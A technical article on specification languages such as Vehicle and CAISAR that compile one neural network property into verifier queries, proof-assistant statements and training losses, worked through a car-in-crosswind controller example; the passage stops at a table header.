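# Languages that compile one neural network property into training losses, verifier queries and proof-assistant statements

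## Why one property has to be written for three kinds of tool

A neural network specification language is a formal language for stating what a trained neural network must do, usually for every input in some region. A compiler translates the statement into input for other programs. The two main examples are Vehicle and CAISAR. Vehicle, developed by researchers at universities in Britain and Australia, compiles one specification into a loss function for training the network, queries for an automatic verifier, and a statement that a proof assistant can use. CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, concentrates on verification and passes one specification to many verifiers.

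Without such a language, an engineer who wants a guarantee about a network inside a larger system has to write the same property in three notations, because each kind of tool can do something the other two cannot.

### Networks, training and properties

A neural network is a function that takes a vector of numbers and returns another vector. It consists of layers. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of biases and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases and applies the activation function to the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

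One of Bollig's example networks has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. It computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, because its weights implement the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. A second network has the same shape but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It appears to compute the maximum with a small error, but three test points cannot establish that, and it is not obvious from the nine weights.

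A training program chooses a network's weights using a loss function, which turns the network's behaviour on a batch of examples into a single number, higher for worse behaviour. The program calculates how the loss changes with each weight, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Engineers often save the trained network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores it as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. According to Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, the main attraction of ONNX is that developers can train a network in one framework and run it in another.

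A property of a network usually has the form "for every input that meets this condition, the output meets that one". In an adaptive cruise control example from Demarchi and colleagues, the network takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. The property requires the acceleration to be between −3 and 1 whenever the speed is between 0 and 50, the relative speed is between −50 and 50, and the distance is between 0 and 150.

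Most verification work has dealt with a different property, local robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as follows. A network f is robust around a given input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and the bars measure distance. For an image classifier the conclusion is often that f assigns x and x̂ to the same class. Interest in the property goes back to work by Szegedy and others, who found that changes to a picture too small to see could alter the classification even in very accurate networks. Robustness has another attraction for verification. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog", and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness only asks that nearby pictures get the same answer,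 so it needs no definition of a dog.

### What each kind of tool can do

Robustness also shows why data alone rarely teaches a property. The formula covers every x within distance ε of x̂, and hardly any of those points are in the training set. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional software is usually close to correct before anyone tries to verify it, whereas networks often fail to learn the desired property from examples. The property therefore has to be part of training, for instance as an extra term in the loss. Even then, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the property holds, because it only means that the training program found few or mild violations at the points it checked.

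Automatic verifiers for neural networks, also called solvers, provide guarantees. Examples are Marabou, PyRAT and α-β-CROWN. A solver takes a query, which is the question of whether any input satisfies the input condition while its output breaks the output condition. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. Bollig proves that an algorithm can in principle always answer this question for ReLU networks and properties in linear arithmetic. But the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and verifying a large network can take hours or days. Some solvers, including Marabou, will in principle always find either a proof or a counterexample. Others overapproximate the set of possible outputs, which is faster but sometimes inconclusive. Solvers using these techniques have verified properties of networks with up to millions of neurons.

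Proof assistants such as Agda, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL check proofs that a person has guided. They suit theorems about whole systems, including theorems by induction that cover unlimited time, but they are poorly suited to neural networks. In the first *Vehicle* paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) cited recent formalisations in Coq (now Rocq) that had handled networks of just 10 or 20 nodes. Three years later, the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant still had only a few hundred neurons. This is partly because of memory limits and partly because people write proofs by splitting a thing into meaningful pieces, which a trained network doesn't have.

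Solvers have been partly extended to cover the rest of the system. Tools such as CORA and JuliaReach compute, without human guidance, which states a network and its physical surroundings can reach together. But Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, note that the resulting guarantees usually cover only a bounded period, and that performance falls quickly as the system or the period grows. These tools would not help to prove that a car in a crosswind never leaves the road, the standard example in the Vehicle papers.

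### The three lemmas

The 2025 Vehicle paper sets out how the separate proofs could fit together. It starts from an ordinary program s that needs some function nobody knows how to write, say from sensor readings to steering commands. That function takes objects in the problem space, which have meaning for people (metres, images, switch positions), and returns results that also have meaning. A network can only approximate the function with help at both ends:

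- an embedding function e turns problem-space objects into vectors of numbers, for example by normalisation, which rescales each quantity to a standard range;
- the network f maps those vectors to other vectors;
- an unembedding function u turns the output vectors back into meaningful results.

The finished system is s(u∘f∘e), where u∘f∘e applies e first, then f, then u. To prove a property Ψ of that system, Daggitt and colleagues introduce two intermediate properties. Φ describes what u∘f∘e must do, in terms of meaningful quantities. Ξ describes what the bare network f must do, in terms of the numbers it receives and returns. The proof then needs three lemmas.

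**System lemma.** For all h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).

**Embedding lemma.** For all g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e).

**Network lemma.** Ξ(f).

The three lemmas compose in two steps. The network lemma gives Ξ(f), so the embedding lemma, substituting f for g, gives Φ(u∘f∘e). Substituting u∘f∘e for h in the system lemma then gives Ψ(s(u∘f∘e)), which is the goal. Only the network lemma mentions the trained network. If the engineers retrain it, they have to prove that lemma again, but the other two still hold as long as e, u and s stay the same.

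The system lemma belongs in a proof assistant because it concerns ordinary symbolic models, and people have decades of experience with such proofs. The network lemma belongs in a solver, once training has made Ξ likely to hold.

### The embedding gap

Neither solvers nor proof assistants are well suited to proving the embedding lemma. Solvers work on vectors of real numbers, but the problem space may contain discrete things such as switches, and e and u may involve any computation. In a proof assistant, the user would have to write out Ξ by hand and reason about it, and Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs, all numbers without units. This also makes it hard to find a suitable Ξ. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this lack of a practical way to link the two halves of the proof.

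Most real systems include some e because networks learn best from normalised data, though feeding the network raw quantities would shrink the gap. Even a very simple e creates work. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows a robustness property for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, but the network receives the brightness minus 0.2860, divided by 0.3530. The permitted range therefore becomes roughly −0.81 to 2.02, and a tolerance of 0.1 in brightness becomes about 0.283. In this example, the person writing the property enters these conversions by hand. If they converted the pixels but forgot the tolerance, they would be asking the solver about a change in brightness of 0.035, about a third of what they meant. The solver might well return a correct proof of a much weaker property than the one intended.

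Discrete values raise a different difficulty, which Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate with an input that is either "Yes" or "No", encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. A query can state that the input equals one of the two, but each such alternative increases the computation needed for verification. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over that interval still covers both real cases, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any possible input.

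### Three copies by hand

Lacking a better method, people have usually written the specification separately for the training framework, the solver and the proof assistant. They must then judge informally whether the three versions state the same property, which is not easy because the notations differ. The loss is a numerical function in a Python program. The query is a set of inequalities relating inputs x₀, x₁, … to outputs y₀, y₁, …. In the proof assistant, the network is a function that larger definitions call.

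Cordeiro and colleagues cite published discrepancies between the property a training method optimises and the property a solver checks, even for plain robustness. Engineers may then train a network for one property and fail to verify another, with no sign of where the fault lies.

The link to the proof assistant can be just as loose. The 2026 paper identifies only one earlier attempt at the same kind of split proof for a physical system containing a neural network, by Teuber and colleagues. They used the solver NCubeV for the network and the prover KeYmaera X for the system, and obtained a guarantee without a time limit. They joined the two results with a pen-and-paper argument, so no program checked that the statement NCubeV verified was the one the KeYmaera X proof assumed.

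Teams retrain networks as new data comes in, so the copy of a network inside a proof assistant is unlikely to be the one in production. Daggitt and colleagues listed this in 2022 among the obstacles to joining solvers and proof assistants. They also listed speed, because a proof assistant constantly rechecks its proofs while the user works, which is impractical if each check starts a solver run of several hours.

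### From solver formats to specification languages

The first languages in this field addressed a smaller problem, the incompatible input formats of different solvers. In 2021 Shriver and colleagues tabulated 13 solvers and found little overlap in their formats. Two of them, Reluplex and Neurify, had hard-coded properties, so checking a new property required changing the solver's source code. Their framework, DNNV, accepts an ONNX network and a property written in a small language embedded in Python. It simplifies the network, rewrites the property into a form that the chosen solver supports, and runs the solver. This raised solvers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

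A shared format for queries was emerging at about the same time. VNN-LIB combines an ONNX file for the network with a text file of constraints in a subset of SMT-LIB, an established language for logic solvers. It owes much of its spread to VNN-COMP, the annual solver competition that began in 2020. In version 1.0, variables that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and those that begin with Y for its outputs. The cruise-control property comes out like this:

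```
; own speed, relative speed, distance
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 50.0)))
(assert (and (<= -50.0 X1) (<= X1 50.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 150.0)))
; an acceleration outside the permitted range
(assert (or (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)))
```

The last line states the opposite of the requirement because VNN-LIB can only express queries about whether a satisfying input exists. Anyone writing a "for every input" property therefore has to negate it first. If they forget, a positive answer means only that at least one input meets the requirement.

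Version 1.0 handles this sort of property, with bounds on the inputs and a condition on the outputs of one network. A good deal lies outside it:

- It assumes one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. A property that compares two networks, or two runs of the same network (monotonicity, for instance), does not fit.
- It has no variables other than the network's own inputs and outputs, so there is nowhere to put a speed in physical units together with the normalisation that converts it.
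- It has no notation for whole tensors and no way to refer to a dataset. The one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines for a single small image.
- It lacks a formal syntax, a type system and a formal semantics.

People work around the one-network limit by merging several networks into a single ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not what runs in deployment, and that solvers cannot then reuse results about one copy of a network for another copy. They also report that, without an official syntax, solver developers implemented incompatible variants of the language. Version 2.0 lifts the one-network limit and supplies the missing formal definitions, but it still has only network variables.

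CAISAR and Vehicle both appeared in 2022. In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) counted more than 20 verification tools from the preceding five years and wanted to spare users the choice among them. Users write specifications in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established program-verification platform. CAISAR translates a specification for whichever solver it calls, negating it when the solver needs that. It can also run several solvers on one problem and combine their answers, which DNNV did not do.

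Vehicle grew out of work on proof assistants. Its first version connected one solver, Marabou, to one proof assistant, Agda, and treated the ONNX file as the only copy of the network. It was used to prove the car theorem for a controller with over 20,000 nodes.

The two designs differ on the embedding gap. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) argue that DNNV and CAISAR require the variables in a specification to enter the network directly or after only a restricted class of transformations, so users cannot in general include normalisation. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey develop Vehicle, which competes with these tools, but Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of CAISAR, also credit only Vehicle with language support for closing the gap in their 2025 survey.

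### The problems listed in 2025

That survey lists five things that neural network verification needs from programming languages. One is a way to address the embedding gap. Another is rigorous semantics, meaning an exact mathematical account of what a specification and a network file denote. ONNX falls short here too, because its documentation explains the convolution operator, a basic component of image networks, in one sentence with no formula. A third is a way to address the implementation gap, the difference between the network a solver analyses and the program that runs. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, while most solvers assume real numbers. A fourth is proof certificates, which would let a small, trustworthy program check a solver's result, since solvers are too large and too heavily optimised to verify. The last is training that uses the same specification as verification.

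The survey marks which existing tools address each problem, at least in part:

| Problem | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous semantics | yes | yes | no | no |
| Embedding gap | yes | no | no | no |
| Implementation gap | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proof certificates | no | no | yes | no |
| Training support | yes | no | no | no |

α-β-CROWN, which the survey counts among the best performers in the competition, has no mark at all. Speed and scale have been the field's priorities, and the competition rewards them.

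Cordeiro and colleagues see two ways forward. Their ideal is a single language that can express the training program, the network and the proofs, so that changing representation becomes an ordinary type conversion. This would require rebuilding much of today's machine-learning software in that language. The alternative, which they describe in their conference slides as more flexible and more scalable, is to keep the existing tools and put a compiler in front of them. Vehicle and CAISAR are compilers of this kind.

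## A car in a crosswind, specified in metres

The Vehicle papers share a running example, a car that has to stay on a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The problem predates neural network verification. *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) gave a machine-checked proof about a small hand-written controller. In their model, every quantity is a whole number, the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1 at each step, and the controller receives only the signs of the car's current and previous positions. They proved that the car never gets more than three units from its intended course, and that it returns to that course if the wind holds steady for at least four steps. The documentation of Imandra, a proof assistant with industrial users, reworks this model.

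In the 2025 Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues allowed fractions, added sensor error and replaced the controller with a neural network. They kept only the first theorem, that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

### The model

The road is 6 metres wide. Only the car's sideways position matters, so 0 is the middle of the road and the edges are at −3 and 3. Four numbers describe the state at any step: the wind speed w, the position p, the car's own sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. At each step the surroundings supply two more numbers, a gust g, by which the wind changes, and an error n in the sensor. The new state, marked with a prime, follows from the old one:

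- w′ = w + g′
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + n′
- v′ = v + c, where c is the controller's output on the readings s′ and s.

The exact conditions appear in the slides of a talk by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*. A gust-error pair is valid if the gust is at most 1 in magnitude and the error at most 0.25. The car is on the road if p is at most 3 in magnitude. The theorem is that the car is on the road after any list of valid pairs. Since the list can have any length, the theorem covers all future time.

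Only changes in the wind have a limit. The wind speed itself can grow forever, and the controller never receives it.

### Where the network's property comes from

The theorem is about a car, but a solver can only check a network, so the first step is to find a property of the controller alone that implies the theorem. This property is the Φ of the three lemmas, and for the car, a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it.

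Take the position one step after p′, and call it p″. By the model,

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + c + w′ + g″.

The second rule of the model gives v + w′ = p′ − p, which is just the distance the car moved sideways in the last step. Substituting that removes both the wind and the velocity:

p″ = c + 2p′ − p + g″.

The controller has readings, though, and not true positions. Each reading is a position plus an error, so p′ = s′ − n′ and p = s − n, and

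p″ = (c + 2s′ − s) − 2n′ + n + g″.

The controller can influence only the bracket. The rest is bad luck, and it has a limit: 2n′ contributes at most 0.5, n at most 0.25 and the gust at most 1, which makes 1.75. Half the road's width is 3. So the car is still on the road at the next step if the bracket stays below 1.25 in size. And as long as the car is on the road, its readings lie within 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 of the middle. This gives the property that the network has to satisfy:

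for all readings s′ and s between −3.25 and 3.25, |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

The quantity 2s′ − s is a straight-line forecast of where the car will be next if it keeps drifting as it did in the last step. The controller must cancel that forecast to within 1.25 metres. If the sensor reads 1.0 and then 1.5, the forecast is 2.0, and the change in velocity must lie between −3.25 and −0.75.

The argument so far covers a single step. To cover all of them, the proof needs induction on a statement that is true at the start and stays true from each step to the next. The proof can use the statement that the last reading is within 3.25 of the middle of the road and within 0.25 of the true position, and that p + v + w is at most 2 in absolute value. "The car is on the road" is too weak by itself, because a car in the middle of the road with a sideways velocity of 10 will be far off it a step later.

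If the car starts in the middle, at rest, in still air, every quantity is zero and the statement holds. Now suppose it holds at some step. The next position is p + v + w plus a gust, so its size is at most 2 + 1 = 3. The car is therefore on the road, and the new reading is within 3.25. Both readings are now in the range where the controller's property applies. The new value of p + v + w equals the bracket plus the sensor errors, so it is at most 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in size, and the statement holds again.

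Imandra's version of the original proof has the same structure. It lists 13 good states, each a pair of a position and the sum of wind and velocity, and shows that one step from any good state leads to a good state. In all 13, the position plus that sum lies between −2 and 2.

The numbers 3.25 and 1.25 follow from the road's half-width H, the largest gust W and the largest sensor error E. The readings go up to H + E, and the controller's margin is H − W − 3E. If E were 0.5 metres, the margin would fall from 1.25 to 0.5, and at two thirds of a metre this argument would leave no margin.

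The formula c = s − 2s′ meets the property perfectly because it makes the bracket zero. The table shows a car with a perfect sensor going through four gusts of +1, first with no steering and then with this formula.

| Step | Wind | Position without steering | Position with c = s − 2s′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

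The property is too weak to guarantee that the car returns to the centre. A controller that always returns s − 2s′ + 1 satisfies it, because the bracketed expression then equals 1. In a steady wind with a perfect sensor, that controller keeps the car permanently one metre off centre, so the second theorem of Boyer, Green and Moore would not follow from it.

### The specification, line by line

A Vehicle specification is a list of declarations. The version below adapts the 2025 paper's specification to the current tutorial's syntax, renames two functions and puts the forecast in its own function. It starts with types and names.

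```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]   -- two sensor readings
type Output = Tensor Real [1]   -- one change in velocity

currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1
velocity       = 0
```

`Tensor Real [2]` is the type of tensors that hold two real numbers. The size is part of the type, and a language whose types can contain values like this is called dependently typed. An exclamation mark looks up an element by its position, counting from 0, so `x ! previousSensor` is the second reading. If someone changed `previousSensor` to 2, Vehicle would reject the file before any solver ran, because a two-element tensor has no position 2.

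The listing in the 2025 paper contains an error of this kind. The function that states the condition on the controller is declared to take an `Output`, which has one element, but it looks up a second element. A type checker finds such errors immediately, while readers tend to miss them.

```
@network
controller : Input -> Output
```

The `@network` line declares the controller's type but not its implementation. The user names an ONNX file when running the compiler, so the same specification can be used for any number of candidate networks. According to the *Networks* page of Vehicle's manual, a network must take one tensor of real numbers and return one. Networks with several input tensors could be supported in principle but aren't implemented. The manual also rules out Boolean inputs, because neither the verifiers nor the training methods support them.

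```
normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0
```

This is the embedding function. It uses `foreach` to build a tensor from a formula for each position i. Here the formula sends −4 metres to 0, the middle of the road to 0.5, and 4 metres to 1. The network's output is already a change in velocity, so the unembedding function is the identity and the specification can omit it.

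```
readingsInRange : Input -> Bool
readingsInRange x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

forecast : Input -> Real
forecast x = 2 * (x ! currentSensor) - (x ! previousSensor)

cancelsForecast : Input -> Bool
cancelsForecast x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! velocity + forecast x < 1.25
```

Both conditions are in metres. The specification applies `normalise` to the readings only when it passes them to the network, and `forecast` uses the unnormalised readings. Someone who knows about cars but nothing about machine learning could compare these lines with the algebra above.

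```
@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . readingsInRange x => cancelsForecast x
```

`@property` marks the statement to train for, verify and export. It must be Boolean, that is, true or false.

This file uses `forall` in two ways. In `readingsInRange` it ranges over the two positions in a tensor, so Vehicle can write the condition out once for each. In `safe` it ranges over every pair of real numbers, which can't be checked one at a time, so this is the part that needs a solver. Vehicle also has `exists` for both purposes.

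Two further declarations connect a specification to the outside world, although the car needs neither. `@parameter` introduces a value that the user supplies when compiling. The Vehicle manual gives the example of a robustness radius, set with `--parameter epsilon:0.1`. It also describes parameters that the compiler infers, such as the common length of a file of training inputs and a file of matching outputs. The two files must then have the same length. `@dataset` introduces data that is too large to write into the specification and is read from an IDX file instead. Vehicle allows quantifiers over this data, as in "for all x in this dataset, the network is robust around x".

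Parameters would suit the car specification well. An engineer could declare the road's half-width, the gust limit and the sensor error, and the specification could compute 3.25 and 1.25 from them. The published version hard-codes both numbers. Daggitt and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that this assumes the same sensor error for every car.

The types can't catch every mistake. If someone swapped the values of `currentSensor` and `previousSensor`, the type checker would accept them because both would still be valid positions. The types also don't record units. In the Vehicle tutorial, the type for unnormalised inputs is just a second name for the type of the network's inputs, which helps human readers but makes no difference to the type checker. It would therefore accept `controller x` in place of `controller (normalise x)`. The solver would then test the network on inputs from −3.25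 to 3.25, mostly outside the 0 to 1 range it was trained on, and would probably find a violation, but this wouldn't show whether the network violates the property on normalised inputs.

### From metres to two queries

To verify the property, the user runs Vehicle with the specification, the ONNX file and the name of a solver, here Marabou. The compiler has to turn `safe` into queries that contain only the network's two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and its output, y. It has a general algorithm for this, but the car example is small enough to translate by hand.

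Marabou looks for a violation, so the first step is to negate the property. A violation is a pair of readings s′ and s, both between −3.25 and 3.25, for which y + 2s′ − s is either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Each of these two cases becomes one query.

Next, the readings have to go, since neither query can mention them. The network receives x₀ = (s′ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (s + 4)/8. Turning these equations round gives

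s′ = 8x₀ − 4 and s = 8x₁ − 4.

The limits on the readings become limits on the inputs:

(−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.

And the expression about the next position becomes

y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

The first kind of violation requires this to be at least 1.25. Moving the 4 across gives the first query:

```
x0 >= 0.09375
x0 <= 0.90625
x1 >= 0.09375
x1 <= 0.90625
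y + 16 x0 - 8 x1 >= 5.25
```

The second query has the same four limits, and its last line is y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75, because −1.25 + 4 = 2.75. Both queries match those that Daggitt and colleagues print as the compiler's output, except that the compiler writes the first inequality with every sign reversed. They state that the network satisfies the specification if and only if neither query has a solution.

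So the two queries together are Ξ, the property of the bare network. None of their numbers comes directly from the road or the sensor. The requirement had symmetric limits of −1.25 and 1.25, but the queries have 2.75 and 5.25. A user of Vehicle doesn't normally see these ten lines, and it would be hard to tell from them that they describe a car, let alone whether they describe it correctly.

The calculation depended on inverting x₀ = (s′ + 4)/8. Because this normalisation was linear, the calculation also produced linear inequalities, which Marabou requires.

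### Counterexamples in metres

If Marabou finds a solution to either query, it returns a pair of network inputs. Suppose it returned x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.25, with an output y of 0. Then y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ = 8 − 2 = 6, which is above 5.25, so this is a real violation, but the input values don't tell an engineer much.

Vehicle converts the numbers back to metres using the same equations. The current reading is 8 × 0.5 − 4 = 0 metres and the previous one is 8 × 0.25 − 4 = −2 metres. The car is in the middle of the road, and the network leaves its velocity unchanged. But the car was two metres to one side at the previous reading, so it is moving fast and will be about two metres to the other side at the next step. With the worst gust and the worst sensor errors, it could reach 2 + 1.75 = 3.75 metres and be off the road. The network's output seems to depend on the car's position but not on its motion.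 An engineer might check whether such pairs of readings are rare in the training data.

Translating a counterexample back into metres also lets a person check the specification. A reading of 7 metres on a road that ends at 3 metres would point to a mistake in the specified limits rather than in the network.

### When the conversion is wrong

Without a tool like this, someone has to do the algebra on paper and type the results into a query file. Mistakes in this process can have very different consequences, as two examples show.

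In the first, the engineer forgets the constant. The input limits are right, but the last lines compare y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ with 1.25 and −1.25 instead of 5.25 and 2.75. For a network that computes s − 2s′ exactly, this expression equals 4 everywhere, so the solver immediately reports a violation and somebody looks for the cause. If the engineer had also made this mistake in the training loss, training would push the network towards a controller for which the expression is close to 0, and the solver would find no violation because the query contains the same error. In metres, that controller's bracket lies between −5.25 and −2.75, so it would aim the car about four metres to one side of the middle, though the edge of the road is only three metres from the middle.

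The second slip produces no warning. The engineer reads the 8 in the formula as the distance to each side, when it is the width of the whole range, and so converts the limits with (s + 8)/16, getting 0.296875 and 0.703125. The rest of the query is correct. For the actual network, which still uses (s + 4)/8, those limits correspond to readings of −1.625 and 1.625 metres. The solver therefore checks the middle half of the range for each reading, which is a quarter of all the pairs. If it finds no violation, it has correctly proved the property only for a car near the middle of the road. The induction requires the property out to 3.25 metres, where a bad decision matters most. A person who joined the two proofs on paper could easily overlook the difference.

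Vehicle rules out both errors, as long as its compiler is correct, because the limits and the constant come from one definition of `normalise`. But Vehicle doesn't check that this definition matches the code that rescales sensor readings in the car. Suppose that code used the road's edges as its range and computed (s + 3)/6. The network would then receive a reading s as the value that stands for 4s/3, and would respond as if the car were a third farther from the middle of the road than it is.

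Suppose again that the network computes s − 2s′ exactly, and that the readings are 2 and then 3. The forecast is 4 metres. The network returns −5.33 instead of −4, so the bracket is −1.33, outside the permitted range. With the worst gust and sensor errors, the car ends up at −3.08, just off the road on the far side. The specification, the queries and the induction would all be correct, but they would apply to a car with different software from this one.

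### A toy, and what it leaves out

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario that they chose mainly because it fits in a paper. The model doesn't limit how quickly the car can change its sideways velocity. If the readings jump from −3.25 to 3.25, the forecast is 9.75 metres, and the property requires the controller to respond with a change of at least −8.5 metres per step, which no real car could achieve. The 2026 paper adds that differential equations would describe the motion better than separate steps, which it uses for simplicity.

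The controller's task is also so easy that it hardly needs a network, since the formula s − 2s′ does it exactly. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether networks can learn properties that are hard to meet. A real controller would have other aims, such as reaching waypoints and avoiding obstacles. Daggitt and colleagues see a general challenge in designing systems so that the safety-critical part can be verified while the network remains free to optimise the rest.

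Some versions of the example have no embedding gap. In Vehicle's tutorial chapter *Exporting to Agda* and in the 2026 paper, the specification has no `normalise` and applies the controller directly to the readings, so the network takes metres as input. Its queries would have limits of −3.25 and 3.25 and a last line of y + 2x₀ − x₁ ≥ 1.25 or ≤ −1.25, which anyone could copy from the requirement by hand. That suits the 2026 paper, which is about the link to proof assistants and in which Daggitt and colleagues prove the road theorem in four of them. They report that they did not use Vehicle's own training backend for this controller.

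## Turning the same property into a training loss

A solver can check whether a network satisfies `safe`, but it can't change the network. To train the network to satisfy the property, the engineer needs a loss that falls as the network gets closer to doing so. Vehicle generates one from the same specification file. Daggitt and colleagues describe the compiler as turning a property into a function that takes the network, along with any datasets and parameters, and returns a number that measures how false the property is.

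Vehicle turns a property into a training loss using a differentiable logic, which replaces each comparison and each "and" or "or" with arithmetic, so that a near miss gets a smaller number than a bad one. A true-or-false result would not distinguish a controller that misses its target by a centimetre from one that misses by ten metres. It would also give the training program no gradient to follow, because a small change to the weights usually leaves a false property false.

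### From `safe` to a Python function

The compiler treats the two halves of `safe` differently. The condition `readingsInRange x` limits the pairs of readings and doesn't involve the network, so changing the weights can't affect it. The compiler attaches it to the `forall` as the region to sample from. The condition `cancelsForecast x` depends on the controller's output, so the compiler turns it into arithmetic.

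The type-checker does the sorting. It replaces the Boolean types in the specification with unknowns and works them out again under a new set of rules, which separate limits on the quantified variables from constraints on the network's behaviour. The user only has to write a few lines of Python, adapted here from the 2025 Vehicle paper:

```python
import vehicle_lang as vcl

how_false = vcl.load_loss_function(
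    specification_path="car.vcl",
    property_name="safe",
    target=vcl.DifferentiableLogic.DL2,
)

for step in range(steps):
    with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
        loss = how_false(controller=network)
    slopes = tape.gradient(loss, network.trainable_weights)
    optimizer.apply_gradients(zip(slopes, network.trainable_weights))
```

The first half is specific to Vehicle, and the loop is ordinary training code for TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. An engineer can add this loss to a data-based loss, use it in reinforcement learning, or apply it to a network that is already trained.

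The sample points are pairs of readings in metres. The specification's own `normalise` converts them before they reach the network, so the Python code contains no rescaling. Training applies the embedding function only in this forward direction, so it doesn't need the inverse that the hand calculation for the solver required.

### The DL2 loss for one pair of readings

Vehicle offers five differentiable logics. The one in the code above is DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, which Fischer and others designed for training networks. In DL2 a true formula has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value. The translation goes as follows:

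- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a exceeds b.
- a ≠ b becomes a small positive constant if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- a < b means "a ≤ b and a ≠ b".
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of the two values.
- "P or Q" becomes their product, which is 0 as soon as either is 0.
- "for all x in this region, P" becomes the largest value that P takes anywhere in the region.

DL2 has no general "not", so a negation has to move inwards until it reaches a comparison, where "not a ≤ b" becomes b < a.

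Suppose the car's current reading is 2 metres, the previous one was 1 metre, and the network returns −1. The forecast is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and adding the network's output gives 2. The property requires this sum to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The lower limit is met and adds nothing to the loss, while the upper limit adds max(2 − 1.25, 0) = 0.75, so the loss at this point is 0.75. If the network returned −3 instead, the sum and the loss would both be 0.

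Between those two outputs, the loss falls by the same amount as the output until the output reaches −1.75. The loss then stays at 0 until the output falls to −4.25, where the other limit takes effect. It is therefore 0 both at an output of −3, in the middle of the permitted range, and at −1.8, which is barely inside it.

Using a product for "or" also gives a useful gradient. If one alternative is violated by 10 and the other by 0.1, the loss is 1. Slightly reducing the second violation lowers the loss a hundred times as much as reducing the first by the same amount, so training mostly improves the alternative that is already nearly true.

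The product is also a reason to take the range condition out of the formula. "P implies Q" means "not P, or Q", and for the car "not P" means that at least one reading is outside its range. Translated in full, the loss would multiply any violation by four distances, from each reading to each end of its range. The product of those distances is about 112 when both readings are 0, but only about 3.4 when the current reading is 3.2 metres and the other is still 0. A violation near the edge of the road would therefore add about a thirtieth as much to the loss as the same violation in the middle, even though the proof about the car depends on the controller being correct near the edge.

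DL2 handles "for all" in the training procedure, not in the language. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives it a definition that works for several logics, based on the average over a ball around the worst point as the ball shrinks. The paper also reports that "for all" and "and" don't generally commute. For the car, this means that two ways of writing `safe` can produce different losses, even though a solver would give the same verdict on both. Take a controller that always returns 0. The expression in the property then ranges from −9.75 to 9.75, and the worst violation at any one point is 8.5. If `safe` were split into one "for all" statement for the upper limit and another for the lower, each would have its own worst point, and DL2 would add their violations to get 17.

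### Logics with truth values from 0 to 1

The other four options, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager, are fuzzy logics, which are much older than DL2. They give every formula a truth value between 0 and 1, where 1 is true, so training has to raise the value. They differ in how they define "and" and "or", and the table gives the definitions from *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Yager logic has an adjustable exponent, which is 2 in the table. With an exponent of 1 it is the same as Łukasiewicz logic, and as the exponent grows it approaches Gödel logic.

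| Logic | a and b | a or b | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
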